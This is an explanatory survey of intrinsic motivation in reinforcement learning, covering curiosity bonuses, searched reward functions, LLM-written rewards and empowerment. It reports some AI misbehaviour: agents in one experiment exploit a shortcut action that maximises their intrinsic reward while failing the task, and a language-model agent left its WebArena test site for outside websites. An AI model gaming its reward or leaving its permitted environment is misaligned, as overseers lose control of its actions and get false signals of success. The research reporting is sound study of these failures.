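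In Breakout, the player bounces a ball off a paddle to knock out bricks. Each hit scores points and leaves a more complicated pattern of bricks, which is harder to predict. When the player runs out of lives, the wall returns to its original state, which the agent has seen many times. An agent that seeks unpredictable pictures therefore learns to hit bricks and stay alive, which raises its score.

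In other games, curiosity did not reliably lead to higher scores. In Pong, the agent learned to sustain longer and longer rallies, but its score levelled off. When curious agents controlled both paddles, the rallies grew so long that the game software malfunctioned. In a few games, such as Atlantis and Ice Hockey, curious agents could do worse than random play.

Burda and colleagues' explanation is that game designers are good at leading players through a series of new challenges, so seeking novelty often means making progress. The designer of the environment therefore also shapes what a curious agent does. In Breakout, the reward function does not include bricks or lives, but the game's designers made skilful play lead to new patterns and failure lead back to the familiar start. If losing had produced a new and surprising picture every time, the same reward function would have trained the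 agent to lose.

A game's designers decide what the agent can find but do not choose its moves, so their influence is more like upbringing than remote control. The Breakout agent's trainers did not tell it to hit bricks, but the game's designers partly did, by making that the interesting thing to do.

### The noisy television

An agent rewarded for prediction error should, in theory, get stuck watching a television that shows random pictures. The large-scale study tested this in a simulated maze of nine rooms. The agent started in the room furthest from the goal and could move forward, turn left or right, or do nothing. It received a reward of 1 for reaching the goal, plus a curiosity bonus for prediction error. Agents given the bonus usually learned to reach the goal every time, while agents without it never found the goal.

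Burda and colleagues then added a television to the maze and gave the agent an action that switched it to a random channel. Learning slowed drastically, whether the agent used learned or random features. In longer runs, though, some agents eventually reached the goal consistently.

The learned features had coped with white noise in the Doom maze. They probably failed here because the agent controlled the television. White noise doesn't help identify which action the agent took, but a change of channel shows that it pressed the button, so training pushes the features to record what is on the screen. The forward model then has to predict the next picture, which is impossible.

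Random network distillation should resist a television with a limited number of channels, because the predictor eventually learns them all. It has more trouble when the pictures are always new. In *Never Give Up*, Badia, Sprechmann and colleagues (2020) tested it in mazes where every piece of wall changed colour at random at each step. The agent learned not to walk into walls, which would have ended the run, but it did not explore, because it could see a new picture at every step by moving back and forth between two squares. An agent that measured novelty with features trained by an inverse model did explore, because the colours had nothing to do with its actions. It followed each branch to its end before turning back.

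Each of these two methods therefore handles a kind of noise that the other cannot. Rewarding learning progress handles both in principle, since there is nothing to learn from noise, but Burda and colleagues found that such methods required a lot of computation and were hard to scale. *Intrinsic Motivation in Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (Latyshev and Panov, 2023) describes another option, training several models on the same experience and rewarding the agent for reaching situations where their predictions disagree. On a coin toss, all the models should eventually give each side a probability of one half. They still couldn't predict individual tosses, but they would no longer disagree, so the reward would disappear.

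### How much weight to give the bonus

The combined reward is a weighted sum of the bonus and the score, r = α·r_int + β·r_ext. The large-scale study's few experiments with a score used 0.01 for α and 1 for β, without tuning. Random network distillation used 1 for α and 2 for β. These weights do not show which agent was more curious, because the methods produce bonuses of different sizes before weighting.

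Latyshev and Panov point out that adding a bonus changes the task. Badia, Piot and colleagues (2020) demonstrate this in *Agent57* with a room of 15 by 15 squares, empty except for one coin. Stepping on the coin gives a reward of 1 and ends the run. An agent rewarded only for the score should go straight to the coin. With a large enough weight on novelty, the best policy is to avoid the coin and visit all the other squares.

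The Never Give Up agent avoids having to settle on one weight. It trains 32 policies in a single network, with values of α from 0 to 0.3. The policy with α at 0 plays purely for the score, and it benefits from what the network learns while training the others. The bonus itself combines the ideas behind the earlier methods:

- An inverse model supplies features that leave out whatever the agent's actions do not affect.
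- A memory stores the features of every picture from the current game. The bonus is roughly 1/√N, where N is the number of similar entries in the memory. The memory starts empty in each new game, so the bonus never disappears for good.
- Random network distillation multiplies the result by a factor between 1 and 5, which is higher for pictures that are unfamiliar across all the games the agent has played.

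The agent averaged 8,400 points in Pitfall!, a game in which no earlier agent had scored above zero without human demonstrations or hand-designed features. But it gave all 32 of its policies the same amount of practice, even in games where exploration helped little.

Agent57, also from DeepMind, adds a selector that picks one of 32 combinations of α and the discount factor γ before each game. The agent plays the whole game with the matching policy, and the selector then records the game score without the curiosity bonus. Over time, it more often picks combinations that have scored well recently, but it keeps trying others. In Gravitar and several other games, it tended to choose exploratory policies early in training and moved towards policies that played for the score. In Hero, it generally chose a high novelty weight throughout.

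Agent57 was the first deep reinforcement learning agent to beat the human benchmark in all 57 games of the standard Atari set. Unlike the corridor robot, it can adjust the strength of its own curiosity during training. However, it bases this adjustment entirely on the game score, which ties its curiosity more closely to the designer's task.

### Scores in Montezuma's Revenge, and later work

| Agent | Frames of play | Score |
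|---|---|---|
| DQN, no bonus (2015) | 200 million | 0 |
| Pseudo-count bonus (2016) | 100 million | 6,600 (best run) |
| Newer learning algorithm, no bonus (2018) | About 2 billion | 2,497 |
| Error in predicting next features (2018) | About 2 billion | 400 |
| Random network distillation (2018) | About 2 billion | 8,152 |
| Never Give Up (2020) | 35 billion | 10,400 |
| Average human player | – | 4,753 |

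These scores are dated, and the amounts of training behind them differ too much for a strict ranking. After 2020, much of the work went into making the methods more efficient or more reliable. Agent57 had needed 78 billion frames to pass the human benchmark in its slowest game, Skiing. *Human-level Atari 200x faster* (2022) built on the same bonus and selector to reduce the amount of play required. *Self-supervised network distillation* (2023) also trains the target network, which the original method left random. By 2024, random network distillation was familiar enough to be used as a ready-made component in research on other subjects, such as forgetting in *Fine-tuning Reinforcement Learning Models is Secretly a Forgetting Mitigation Problem* (2024).

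Noise was still a research problem in 2025, when Hou and colleagues proposed their learning-progress method. Researchers have also taken the idea beyond games. *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) includes intrinsic motivation in its survey of ways to make language models explore during training.

### What the builders counted as success

According to Badia and colleagues in *Never Give Up*, researchers usually train an agent on the score and the bonus together but measure its performance on the score alone. Researchers have also used the score to tune the bonus. *Never Give Up* compared settings by the agent's performance in Montezuma's Revenge and Pitfall!, and found that a maximum α of 0.3 gave better average scores on hard games than 0.2 or 0.5.

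A bonus chosen this way may suit one game but not others. *Benchmarking Bonus-Based Exploration Methods on the Arcade Learning Environment* (2019) compared several bonuses, nearly all tuned on Montezuma's Revenge. On other hard-to-explore games, the ranking changed, and occasional random moves did about as well as the bonuses. The paper concludes that earlier progress on these games may be due to better learning algorithms, not necessarily better exploration. Similarly, in the Agent57 results, a related agent with no curiosity bonus, whose selector adjusted only the discount factor, beat the human benchmark in 54 of the 57 games, so the bonus could have been decisive in only a few.

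Some builders measured exploration directly, for example by counting the rooms an agent visited. Burda and colleagues went furthest in their large-scale study. They gave the agents no score in the main experiments and called the score only a proxy for exploration. But they described their wider goal as using environments without rewards to improve performance on "a task of interest".

In Never Give Up, Badia and colleagues trained a single agent with 32 policies, 31 of which were rewarded for seeking novelty. All the scores they reported for the full agent came from the remaining policy, which received no novelty reward, so exploration was a means to the score even within one agent.

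## Play that emerges from a search over reward functions: the boxes experiment

In every system described so far, a person wrote the formula for curiosity, even where the game score determined how much weight it got. Satinder Singh, Richard Lewis, Andrew Barto and Jonathan Sorg instead defined success over a simulated animal's lifetime, then had a program try tens of thousands of reward functions to find the one that led to the most success. In one experiment, the best function made the animal open boxes over and over, long before any of them contained food.

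### The optimal reward framework

Evolution favours whatever leaves the most descendants, so Barto asks, following the economists Samuelson and Swinkels, why people want anything else. The economists' answer is that wanting only descendants would work best for a creature that fully understood how the world works, but one without that understanding does better if it also wants food and sex, which tend to lead to descendants.

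Singh, Lewis and Barto (2009), in *Where Do Rewards Come From?*, turned this idea into a search problem with four parts:

- an agent A, which is a complete learning program except that it has no reward function yet
- a set R of reward functions that the agent could use
- a collection of environments, and a distribution P that gives the chance of each
- a fitness function F, which takes the full history h of one life and returns a number

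The optimal reward function r* is then

r* = arg max_{r ∈ R} 𝔼[F(h)], where E ∼ P and h ∼ ⟨A(r), E⟩

An agent lives in a randomly drawn environment E, learns from the reward function r, and gets a fitness score for its lifetime. The optimal reward function is the one with the highest average score. For example, if two environments are equally likely and fitness is the number of meals eaten, a reward function that leads to 24 meals in one and 20 in the other (an average of 22) is better than one that leads to 10 and 30 (an average of 20).

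The agent never receives the fitness score. It learns only from r, and it starts each life with no information about its environment. The search can therefore select a reward function that exploits what all the environments have in common, leaving the agent to learn what differs between them.

R includes the fitness-based reward function, which rewards exactly the events that count as fitness, such as meals. The optimal function in R therefore can never do worse than this one on average. The experiments tested whether some other function does better.

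### Two boxes in a grid

*Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning* (Singh, Lewis and colleagues, 2010) gives the fullest account of the boxes experiment. The animal lives on a 6 × 6 grid divided into four rooms by walls with gaps. Two of the grid's four corners each contain a box. The boxes stay in place throughout a life, but their locations vary between lives.

The agent can move in four directions, open a box or eat. A closed box normally contains prey. When the agent opens it, the box is half-open for one step, and the agent must eat on the next step or the prey escapes. An open box has a 10% chance of closing at each step. The agent is satiated for one step after a meal and hungry at all other times. Fitness is the number of meals.

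The agent learns by Q-learning, a standard method that keeps a table of estimates. Each entry Q(s, a) estimates the discounted future reward for taking action a in state s. After every step the program updates the entry:

new Q(s, a) = (1 − α)·Q(s, a) + α·[r + γ·max Q(s′, b)]

where r is the reward, s′ the next state, b any action available there, α the learning rate and γ the discount factor, set to 0.99. Like DQN, the agent mostly takes the action with the highest estimate.

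The candidate reward functions depended only on whether the agent was hungry and on the state of the two boxes, not on the agent's location. This gives seven possible combinations. The team tried about 54,000 ways of assigning values between −1 and 1 to these combinations, and averaged the results over 200 randomly drawn environments.

In the first version of the experiment, a life lasted 10,000 steps and closed boxes always contained food. In the second, a life lasted 20,000 steps and the boxes stayed empty for the first 10,000. No reward function could produce fitness in that first half, so one could gain an advantage there only through what the agent learned.

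### Why the agent opens empty boxes

These are the winning values for the 20,000-step life, next to those of the best fitness-based function:

| Agent's state | Best reward function | Best fitness-based function |
|---|---|---|
| Satiated, both boxes open | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Satiated, one box open | 0.3 | 0.5 |
| Hungry, one box half-open | −0.01 | −0.01 |
| Hungry, no box half-open | −0.05 | −0.01 |

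While the boxes are empty, the agent is always hungry and every reward it gets is negative, so it can only try to reduce its losses. Under the winning function, it loses 100 × 0.05 = 5 points over a hundred steps if it opens no boxes. If it opens a box once every ten steps, it loses only 0.01 points on each of those ten steps, and its total loss is 0.1 + 4.5 = 4.6 points. The agent therefore learns the way to the boxes and keeps opening them. Under the fitness-based function, it loses 1 point over a hundred hungry steps whatever it does, so opening boxes doesn't reduce its loss.

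Adding the same constant to every reward leaves the best behaviour unchanged, so we can add 0.05 throughout, which turns the smaller penalty into a bonus of 0.04 for opening a box. The negative values still help the agent explore early in life. Its table of estimates starts close to zero, so actions it has tried soon look worse than those it hasn't, and it tries more new ones. In the 10,000-step life with food throughout, the winning function gave a half-open box an outright positive reward, 0.1 or 0.2 depending on the other box.

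When food appeared at step 10,000, the agent with the winning function was already opening boxes, and it began eating at a nearly constant rate. The agent with the fitness-based function had not yet learned that opening a box leads to food, and its rate of eating rose slowly.

The two agents also settled into different habits. The first ran back and forth between the boxes and ate from both. An open box takes ten steps on average to close, and the trip to the other box is usually shorter than that. The second mostly waited beside one box for it to close. Some other reward functions kept both boxes open more of the time than the winning one did, but their agents did not stop to eat.

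### A search that found novelty-seeking

A second experiment comes closer to curiosity as earlier engineers had defined it. A bird lives on a 3 × 3 grid of three dead-end corridors. A worm is at the end of one of them, and when the bird eats it, another appears at the end of a different corridor. The bird cannot see a worm until it stands on the same square. The bird plans its moves with a model of the world built on the false assumption that its current observations tell it everything relevant.

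Each candidate reward function was a weighted sum of two terms:

r = β_F·(1 if satiated, otherwise 0) + β_c·(1 − 1/c)

where c is the number of steps since the bird last took the same action in the same situation. If it did so on the previous step, the second term is 0. If it did so ten steps ago, the term is 0.9.

| Reward function | β_F | β_c | Worms eaten in 10,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eating only | 1 | 0 | 1.1 |
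| None (random moves) | 0 | 0 | 60.5 |
| Best found | 0.147 | 0.989 | 408.7 |

A bird rewarded only for eating caught about one worm in its life. Its model led it to expect worms where it had eaten before, so it got stuck. The best reward function gave almost seven times as much weight to doing something the bird had not done recently as to eating, and a bird with this function searched the corridors systematically.

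Intrinsic reward was useful here because the agents had limitations. Singh and colleagues acknowledge that a simple reward for eating would have been enough if the agents had had unlimited time, unchanging surroundings and full information. They contrast their rewards with "shaping rewards", which are commonly used to speed up learning without changing which policy is best. The influence of a shaping reward fades as the agent learns. In the boxes experiment it could have faded before the food arrived, but the agent needed a permanent change in its behaviour.

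### A difference of degree

Barto preferred a continuum to a sharp line, and that continuum comes from these experiments. Singh and colleagues place a reward on it by how directly the rewarded behaviour serves fitness. Sex contributes to reproductive success more directly than childhood play does, but both only make it more likely.

In another experiment on the same grid, also from the 2009 paper, the agent gained fitness only by eating, but it could not eat while thirsty. The best of 3,240 reward functions penalized the agent 0.05 for each step on which it was both hungry and thirsty, and 0.01 for each step on which it was only hungry. Singh and colleagues call the reward for water extrinsic and the reward for opening boxes intrinsic. Yet drinking and opening boxes each reduce the penalty from 0.05 to 0.01, and neither adds any fitness by itself.

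Barto compares the distinction to the one between basic and applied research. Basic research often proves useful, but it takes longer and is less certain to do so, and someone watching a scientist at work might not be able to tell which kind of research it was. He still thinks the distinction is worth keeping because it reminds engineers that a reward can depend on what a robot remembers and has learned.

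The continuum describes how a reward relates to fitness, and that relation can change while the agent stays the same. If the experimenters had counted opened boxes as fitness, the same reward for opening them would have moved to the extrinsic end. What the reward function measures provides a clearer distinction. The reward for opening a box is tied to a particular outcome and is as large for the thousandth opening as for the first. It is not intrinsic by Oudeyer and Kaplan's test, which looks for a comparison between pieces of information. The bird's reward for neglected actions comes closer to being intrinsic, since it depends on the bird's own history. The boxes agent behaved playfully, but its reward function was much like one for an ordinary task.

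### Is intrinsic reward always a proxy?

In these experiments, the intrinsic reward was a proxy for fitness because the experimenters chose it to increase fitness. The experiments showed that searching for a reward function that leads to more meals can produce one that rewards play. This does not mean that every intrinsic reward is a proxy for some further objective. A programmer could reward a robot for surprise out of idle interest, without testing whether surprise is useful for anything. Someone could invent a fitness measure that the robot's reward happens to serve, but that would not show that anyone had used the measure to choose the reward.

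Fitness explains only why the agent has a reward for opening boxes. During the first 10,000 steps, the agent had never found food, and nothing in its table of estimates represented food it might find later. If the boxes had stayed empty, the same reward would have kept favouring opening them.

A recent experiment separated a searched reward from the goal it was meant to serve. Metoyer (2026), in *Found by Search, Broken by a Shortcut*, gave agents in small grid worlds four artificial "needs": to see a new view, to pick something up, to drop something, and to open or close a door or box. Each need is a number h between 0 and 1 that starts at 0.5 and falls when the matching event happens. The intrinsic reward is the fall in

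V = w₁h₁² + w₂h₂² + w₃h₃² + w₄h₄²

The search chose twelve numbers: the weights w, how far each event lowers its need, and how fast the need grows back. It scored them by how well the agents learned two tasks with keys and doors.

The selected reward also helped on a third task that was not used in the search. Averaged over training, agents with this reward succeeded in 46% of attempts, compared with 0.4% for agents with only the task reward and 6% for agents with a simple novelty bonus. A hand-designed reward that singled out the right key and door did better, at 77%.

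Metoyer then retrained agents on one of the original tasks with an extra action that set all four needs to zero. The selected weights add up to about 2.56, so V starts at 2.56 × 0.25 = 0.64. Agents that take this action at the start collect all 0.64, the most intrinsic reward they can get in an attempt. Average success fell from 83% to 14%, below the 29% that agents without intrinsic reward had achieved in separate runs. Late in training, the agents took this action less often than they would have by chance, but their other actions were still close to random. They could collect the intrinsic reward without touching a key or a door, so it probably gave them little guidance on the task.

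The search had never included such an action, so it could not reject rewards that were vulnerable to it. The reward served the designer's goal only under conditions like those in the search.

### Learning the reward during training

Trying 54,000 reward functions is feasible on a tiny grid, but most tasks take far too long to learn for such a search. Later researchers adjusted the reward gradually while the agent was training. Metoyer reports that Sorg and colleagues did this in 2010 for agents with limited abilities, and that Zheng and colleagues did it in 2018 for policy-gradient agents, which learn by making small changes to their policy in the direction that increases reward.

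These methods run an inner update, which changes the policy to earn more intrinsic reward, and an outer update, which changes the intrinsic reward so that the resulting policy earns more extrinsic reward. Wang, Hu and colleagues (2022), in *Automatic Reward Design via Learning Motivation-Consistent Intrinsic Rewards*, found a simpler way to do the outer update. Their intrinsic reward is a weighted sum of events such as eating and drinking. At each update, the program computes the direction in which each reward would push the policy, then adjusts the weights to reduce the angle between the two directions. The paper calls these directions "motivations" and uses the extrinsic reward to define the goal.

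*Reward Design for Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2025) uses a version of the outer update that extends the approach from policy-gradient agents to any reinforcement learning agent. Other searches have produced whole curiosity formulas. Metoyer reports that Alet and colleagues (2020) searched over short programs that compute curiosity and found two that matched or beat published ones in quite different domains.

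### Reward functions written by language models

A language model can write a reward function as ordinary computer code, which allows a much wider range of rules than a list of weights. In Eureka (2024), a model writes a batch of reward functions, a simulator trains a robot with each, and the model revises the best one. People scripted that procedure. Li, Tan and Wang (2026), in *Beyond Scripted Search*, let the language model direct more of the search itself:

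1. The model looks through the records of earlier reward functions, including their scores, learning curves and error messages.
2. It writes notes on what went wrong and a new batch of reward functions.
3. A separate evaluator trains a policy with each function, scores it by the task's own measure of success, and adds the results to the records.

The model cannot change the scores or run the evaluator. A fixed schedule determines when it improves the best function so far and when it starts over.

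Li and colleagues tested the method on ten tasks for a pair of simulated robot hands, such as stacking blocks and opening a bottle, with up to 128 reward functions per task. The best functions led to an average success rate of 92%, compared with 79% for Eureka, the strongest of five rival methods. When success was the only reward, the rate was 1.4%, so the hands, like the bird that was rewarded only for eating, learned poorly from the designers' real objective.

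Although a machine wrote these functions, they are closer to extrinsic rewards than to curiosity, because they mostly measure progress towards a set goal, such as closing a door.

### Who is the designer?

When a search or a language model writes the reward, the work of design is divided:

| System | Who set the measure of success? | What limited the possible rewards? | What settled the final reward? |
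|---|---|---|---|
| Boxes experiment | People | Seven states that people chose | Trying about 54,000 functions |
| Wang and colleagues | People | Weights on events that people chose | Gradient updates |
| Li and colleagues | People | Code that the model could write | A language model and test results |

The people in the first two rows had more influence than the word "search" suggests. Singh and colleagues included the term for neglected actions because they expected systematic exploration to help the bird. The search gave that term a large weight but could not have created it. A language model is far less constrained and may write a rule that no person involved had thought of.

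People have kept control of the measure of success longest. *Discovering Reinforcement Learning Interfaces with Large Language Models* (2026) automates the choice of the agent's reward and even of what it observes, but starts from a given measure of success for a whole run. In a 2026 system that Li and colleagues describe, a model that understands images and text also does part of the scoring, but it still judges the agent's behaviour against the task instructions given to the model.

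A reward found by search is more like a genetic endowment than a handwritten reward is. Nobody had to decide that the boxes agent should play, but its reward values were fixed before its life began and it could not change them. The gradient methods do change the reward during training, but they derive every change from the extrinsic reward. Without it, the program would have no way to rank one intrinsic reward above another.

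## Agents rewarded for their own control: empowerment

An engineer who wants to reward a robot for control instead of learning progress needs a measure of control that works without a task. Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv (2005) proposed one called empowerment in *All Else Being Equal Be Empowered*. It is the maximum amount of information that an agent's actions can carry into what the agent later senses.

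The idea of empowerment comes from the observation that animals, people and board-game players benefit from having more options. High status gives a chimpanzee more choice of mates, money lets a person do more things, and Othello players should prefer positions that leave them more moves, other things being equal. These advantages are useful even to someone who doesn't yet know what to do with them. Jung, Polani and Stone (2012), in *Empowerment for Continuous Agent-Environment Systems*, give the example of a goalkeeper facing a penalty, who stands in the middle of the goal to keep both sides within reach. *Information-Theoretic Policy Pre-Training with Empowerment* (2025) describes empowerment as a stand-in for this kind of preparedness.

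### Control as information

Suppose a friend secretly presses one of four buttons on a robot, and you see only the robot's next sensor reading. If every button leads to the same reading, you learn nothing about which one your friend pressed. If each button leads to a different reading, you learn exactly which one it was. Picking out one of four equally likely buttons takes two yes-or-no questions, so the reading carries 2 bits of information about the action. This quantity is the mutual information between action and reading:

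I(A; S) = H(S) − H(S | A)

where A is the action, S is the reading, H(S) is your uncertainty about the reading in bits, and H(S | A) is the uncertainty that would remain if you knew the action.

The result depends on how often your friend presses each button. Jung and colleagues describe an agent with 100 actions, 99 of which have the same result. If the agent picks all 100 equally often, the reading is nearly always the same and carries only about 0.08 bits. If it picks the one unusual action half the time, the reading carries 1 bit. The agent has two distinct options in both cases, and the 1-bit figure reflects that. The highest figure that any way of choosing can achieve is called the channel capacity, which is communication engineers' term for the most information a line can carry.

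Klyubin and colleagues treat the agent's own body and surroundings as such a line, with actions going in and sensor readings coming out. The n-step empowerment of a situation x is

Eₙ(x) = max I(A₁, A₂, …, Aₙ; S)

where A₁ to Aₙ are the next n actions, S is the sensor reading after the last of them, and the maximum covers every way of choosing the actions, starting from x.

An agent rewarded for empowerment works out the maximum influence it could have in each situation it could move to, then moves to the one where that maximum is highest. It does not have to carry out the actions that would achieve the maximum.

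### A grid example

If every action has only one possible result, empowerment is the base-2 logarithm of the number of different sensor readings the agent can bring about. For example, suppose a robot on a large square grid can move in four directions or stay put, and its sensor reports its position. It has 25 possible sequences of two actions, but these lead to only 13 different cells.

| Robot's situation | Cells it can reach in two steps | Two-step empowerment |
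|---|---|---|
| In the open | 13 | 3.7 bits |
| Against a straight wall | 9 | 3.2 bits |
| In a corner | 6 | 2.6 bits |
| Trapped or disabled | 1 | 0 bits |

A robot that maximises this number will leave the corner. It will also avoid being disabled, even without a penalty for damage, because a disabled robot gets the same reading whatever action it selects.

Unlike the rewards for novelty and learning, empowerment doesn't run out when the robot has learned everything about its surroundings. A cell in the open is still worth 3.7 bits on the hundredth visit. But empowerment also gives the robot little reason to explore, so Salge, Glackin and Polani present it in *Empowerment* (2013) as a complement to curiosity. Empowerment still passes Oudeyer and Kaplan's test for an intrinsic motive, because it compares actions with sensor readings, whatever the readings are about.

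### Why noise and poor sensors lower it

Suppose an agent has two buttons, one that turns a lamp on and one that turns it off. If the buttons always work, the agent has 1 bit of empowerment over the lamp. If they do the opposite 10% of the time, empowerment falls to about 0.53 bits. If they do the opposite half the time, the lamp is random and empowerment is 0.

This protects an empowered agent from the noisy television in the maze, which switched to a random channel when the agent pressed a button. The picture can only show whether the agent pressed the button, so the television adds at most 1 bit, however many channels it has. A remote control that reliably selected any of 32 channels would add 5 bits.

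Empowerment depends on an agent's sensors as well as its actions. Klyubin and colleagues put a box on the grid and calculated five-step empowerment around it. Without the box, the agent can reach 61 cells, which gives 5.93 bits. If the agent can both push and see the box, empowerment rises to as much as 7.79 bits near it, because the agent can bring about different combinations of its own position and the box's. If the agent can push the box but not see it, empowerment is 5.93 bits everywhere, as if there were no box. A box that cannot move lowers empowerment slightly, because it blocks some routes.

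An agent also loses empowerment if it doesn't know its current position, because it then can't predict what its position reading will be after one step north.

Longer plans and more powerful sensors can leave an agent with no reason to prefer one state over another. In a maze of 100 cells, an agent that looks 100 steps ahead can reach every cell from every other, so all cells have the same empowerment. Something similar happens if its sensors record every action it has ever taken, since every sequence of actions then leads to a different reading. Salge and colleagues call this the "Tragedy of the Greek Gods", because beings with unlimited knowledge and power would find no place better than another.

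### Balancing without a reward for balance

Jung and colleagues tested empowerment on a simulated pendulum whose motor is too weak to lift it straight up and has to swing it back and forth to build up speed. Engineers usually reward a learning system for getting the pendulum upright, but this program received no such reward. At each step it predicted where each of five motor settings would take the pendulum, calculated the three-step empowerment of each resulting state, and chose the setting that led to the highest value.

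The program swung the pendulum up and kept it balanced, behaving almost exactly like a program designed to reach the top as fast as possible. The upright position offers more control because a small push there decides which way the pendulum falls, while at the bottom gravity pulls it back after one.

The same method kept a simulated bicycle upright for 20 seconds from a wide range of starting positions. Once the bicycle has fallen, no action makes any difference, so its empowerment is zero. A two-jointed gymnast also swung up into a handstand and held it, though the experimenters had given it a ready-made action for balancing near that position.

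In another test, the program had to learn how the pendulum moved while controlling it. It settled into balancing within 3 attempts. RMAX, a standard learning algorithm with an explicit reward for balancing, took 23 to 165 attempts, depending on how finely it divided up the possible positions and speeds. RMAX balanced somewhat better in the end. The empowerment program had an advantage in this comparison because it could generalise between similar positions, while RMAX had to try each division separately.

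These tasks suit empowerment because success means avoiding a state in which the program's actions have no effect. If the task had been to hold the pendulum at a slant, the program would have moved it away from the target. Jung and colleagues used trial and error to choose the planning horizon and the amount of simulated noise for each task. Too little noise would have made the program count tiny differences as separate outcomes, and too much would have prevented it from telling its actions apart.

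### Stairs, bridges and lava

An agent can raise its empowerment by moving somewhere better or by changing its surroundings. Salge, Glackin and Polani (2014), in *Changing the Environment Based on Empowerment as Intrinsic Motivation*, studied how an agent changes its surroundings in a simulated world of blocks inspired by Minecraft. The agent could move, pick up a block, put it down or destroy it. It chose each action by estimating how many different positions it could reach in the next 15 steps.

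Three agents used this same rule but had different bodies. After 1,000 turns, they had usually left different worlds behind:

- An agent that could climb one block at a time dug into the ground and used the blocks to build staircases.
- An agent that could fly cleared away the blocks in the middle, since they only got in its way.
- An agent that could not climb mostly stayed where it was. If it had dug down, it could not have got back up.

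In a second world, a stream of lava separated the climbing agent from a larger area. The agent would die if it was directly beside, above or below a lava block. It usually picked up a block, placed it over the stream and crossed. It chose each action only for the empowerment of the next state, though it looked as if it had planned to reach the other side. Carrying a block gave it more options, and so did placing the block over the lava.

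In a third world the lava spread. Agents built islands, dug sealed caves or stopped the flow with dams and trenches, and none died in about 50 trials. A penalty for touching lava could also have kept them alive, but it would not have led them to enlarge their caves afterwards, as these agents did.

The experimenters gave the agents an exact model of the world, including how blocks and lava behave, so the agents could predict the result of an action before taking it. The experiment therefore shows what an agent with this reward would do with good knowledge of its world, but not how it would get that knowledge.

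When several agents share a world, one agent's control can interfere with another's. In *Multi-Agent Empowerment and Emergence of Complex Behavior in Groups* (2026), Shah, Polani and colleagues connected two simulated pendulums and had each agent maximise its own empowerment. Agents of similar strength cooperated, while a stronger agent dominated a weaker one. In a simulated flock of 125 agents, the same reward split the group into two bands heading in opposite directions. An earlier study rewarded agents for the number of different views they could reach, and its flock stayed together. Shah and colleagues conclude that it matters what an agent senses. They also define an altruistic agent that maximises another agent's empowerment, an idea other researchers have used to build assistants for people.

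### When there are too many actions to check

The block-world agent had 12 actions, so there were about 15 quadrillion possible sequences of 15 steps. For each estimate, Salge and colleagues tried 1,000 random sequences and counted the positions they led to. This method works when each action has one certain result and many sequences lead to the same position, but it can't be applied directly when results are uncertain.

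In small worlds where actions have uncertain results, engineers can compute empowerment with the Blahut–Arimoto algorithm. It starts by giving every action sequence the same probability, then repeatedly raises the probability of sequences with distinctive results until the information between actions and results stops increasing. But it requires the probability of every result for every sequence, and the number of sequences grows exponentially with the horizon. The agent must also repeat the calculation for every situation it might move to.

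Variational methods estimate, rather than calculate, how much information the result carries about the agent's actions. A neural network looks at the starting state and the result and tries to guess which actions led from one to the other. If it guesses well, the actions must have affected the result in a recognizable way. Suppose the agent chooses among four actions with equal probability, and the network gives a probability of one half to the action the agent took. The score is log₂(0.5/0.25) = 1 bit. A network that gave that action a probability of one would score 2 bits. On average, a weak network can only underestimate the information, so training it to guess better brings the estimate closer to the true value.

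Skill discovery applies the same idea to whole ways of behaving. A skill is a policy with a label, such as a number from one to eight. Unlike a fixed sequence of actions, it can respond to what happens along the way. As the agent practises its skills, a second network predicts which one it is using from the states it reaches. Training rewards the agent for making its skills easy to tell apart. If the network can always identify which of eight equally common skills the agent is using, the states carry log₂ 8 = 3 bits of information about the skill.

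*Scaling Empowered Agents* (Ji, Lin and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes learning many skills from seeking empowerment. An agent in a corner can learn to use its few options well without leaving the corner. The method therefore trains two policies. The first learns distinguishable skills, which provide an estimate of each starting point's empowerment. The second receives this estimate as its reward and learns to reach places where many skills are possible. In each round of training, the second policy moves the agent somewhere, and then the first tries a skill from there.

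Ji and colleagues tested the method in a fast version of Crafter, a survival game with 17 actions in which the player gathers materials, makes tools and fights enemies. Early in training, the agents learned to make and use tools and to build houses at night, when enemies appear. Earlier methods had produced such behaviour only in much simpler worlds.

However, the researchers measured empowerment only over the agent's inventory, the items it carries. If they had included health and hunger, the agent could have earned reward for being able to make itself less healthy, because that is also a form of control.

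### Estimating the empowerment of language-model agents

Song, Gore and Kleiman-Weiner (2026), in *Estimating the Empowerment of Language Model Agents*, used empowerment as a measurement rather than a reward. They wanted to know how capable an agent is without writing a separate test for every goal. Their agents were language models that act by producing text, for example to choose a link on a web page.

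Their method, EELMA, measures effective empowerment, the influence an agent has through the actions it tends to choose. Klyubin and colleagues' original measure is of the influence an agent could have if it chose its actions for maximum effect. *Active Inference* (2026) makes a related distinction between the control an environment allows, the control an agent believes it has and the control it can use.

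EELMA works from records of what the agent saw and did:

1. A language model turns each observation and action into a list of numbers. Training brings different descriptions of the same situation close together, so that "at x=2, y=1" and "stands at x,y=2,1" don't count as separate places.
2. One network learns to pick out the observation that really came later from a set of wrong ones, using the current observation alone. Another does the same using the current observation and the action.
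3. The program subtracts the first network's score from the second's. The average difference is the estimate of empowerment.

Suppose an agent on a shop's home page later reaches the checkout 15% of the time overall, but 60% of the time after clicking a certain link. When it clicks that link and reaches the checkout, the click contributes log₂(0.60/0.15) = 2 bits.

Song and colleagues first checked the method on text versions of a grid and the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle about moving disks between rods. These worlds are small enough that the researchers could calculate empowerment directly, and the estimates followed the true values closely, with rank correlations of 0.80 to 0.94. When they removed the prompt's instruction to reason step by step before acting, the agents' empowerment fell from 0.19 to 0.01 bits on the grid and from 0.29 to 0.09 bits in the puzzle.

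The team then tested four models, all now superseded, in WebArena, a set of realistic websites with tasks to complete. In three of the four areas, estimated empowerment rose with task reward, with correlations of 0.83 to 0.94. The shopping area showed no clear relationship, perhaps because its tasks depended more on reasoning about prices than on navigating the site. Across all four areas, the correlation was only 0.39, but simpler measures, such as the variety of pages visited, had lower correlations.

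Some high empowerment scores had little to do with ability. Qwen2.5-32B did badly on the Reddit tasks but had high empowerment. In 40% of its attempts, it had left the test site for outside websites, including the real Reddit, where it could reach many pages unrelated to its task. In a customer-service test for a shop, smaller models scored higher than larger ones because they made up invalid commands and received many different error messages. All the models failed nearly all of these tasks. Empowerment therefore seems to be a useful sign of ability only among agents that are making some progress.

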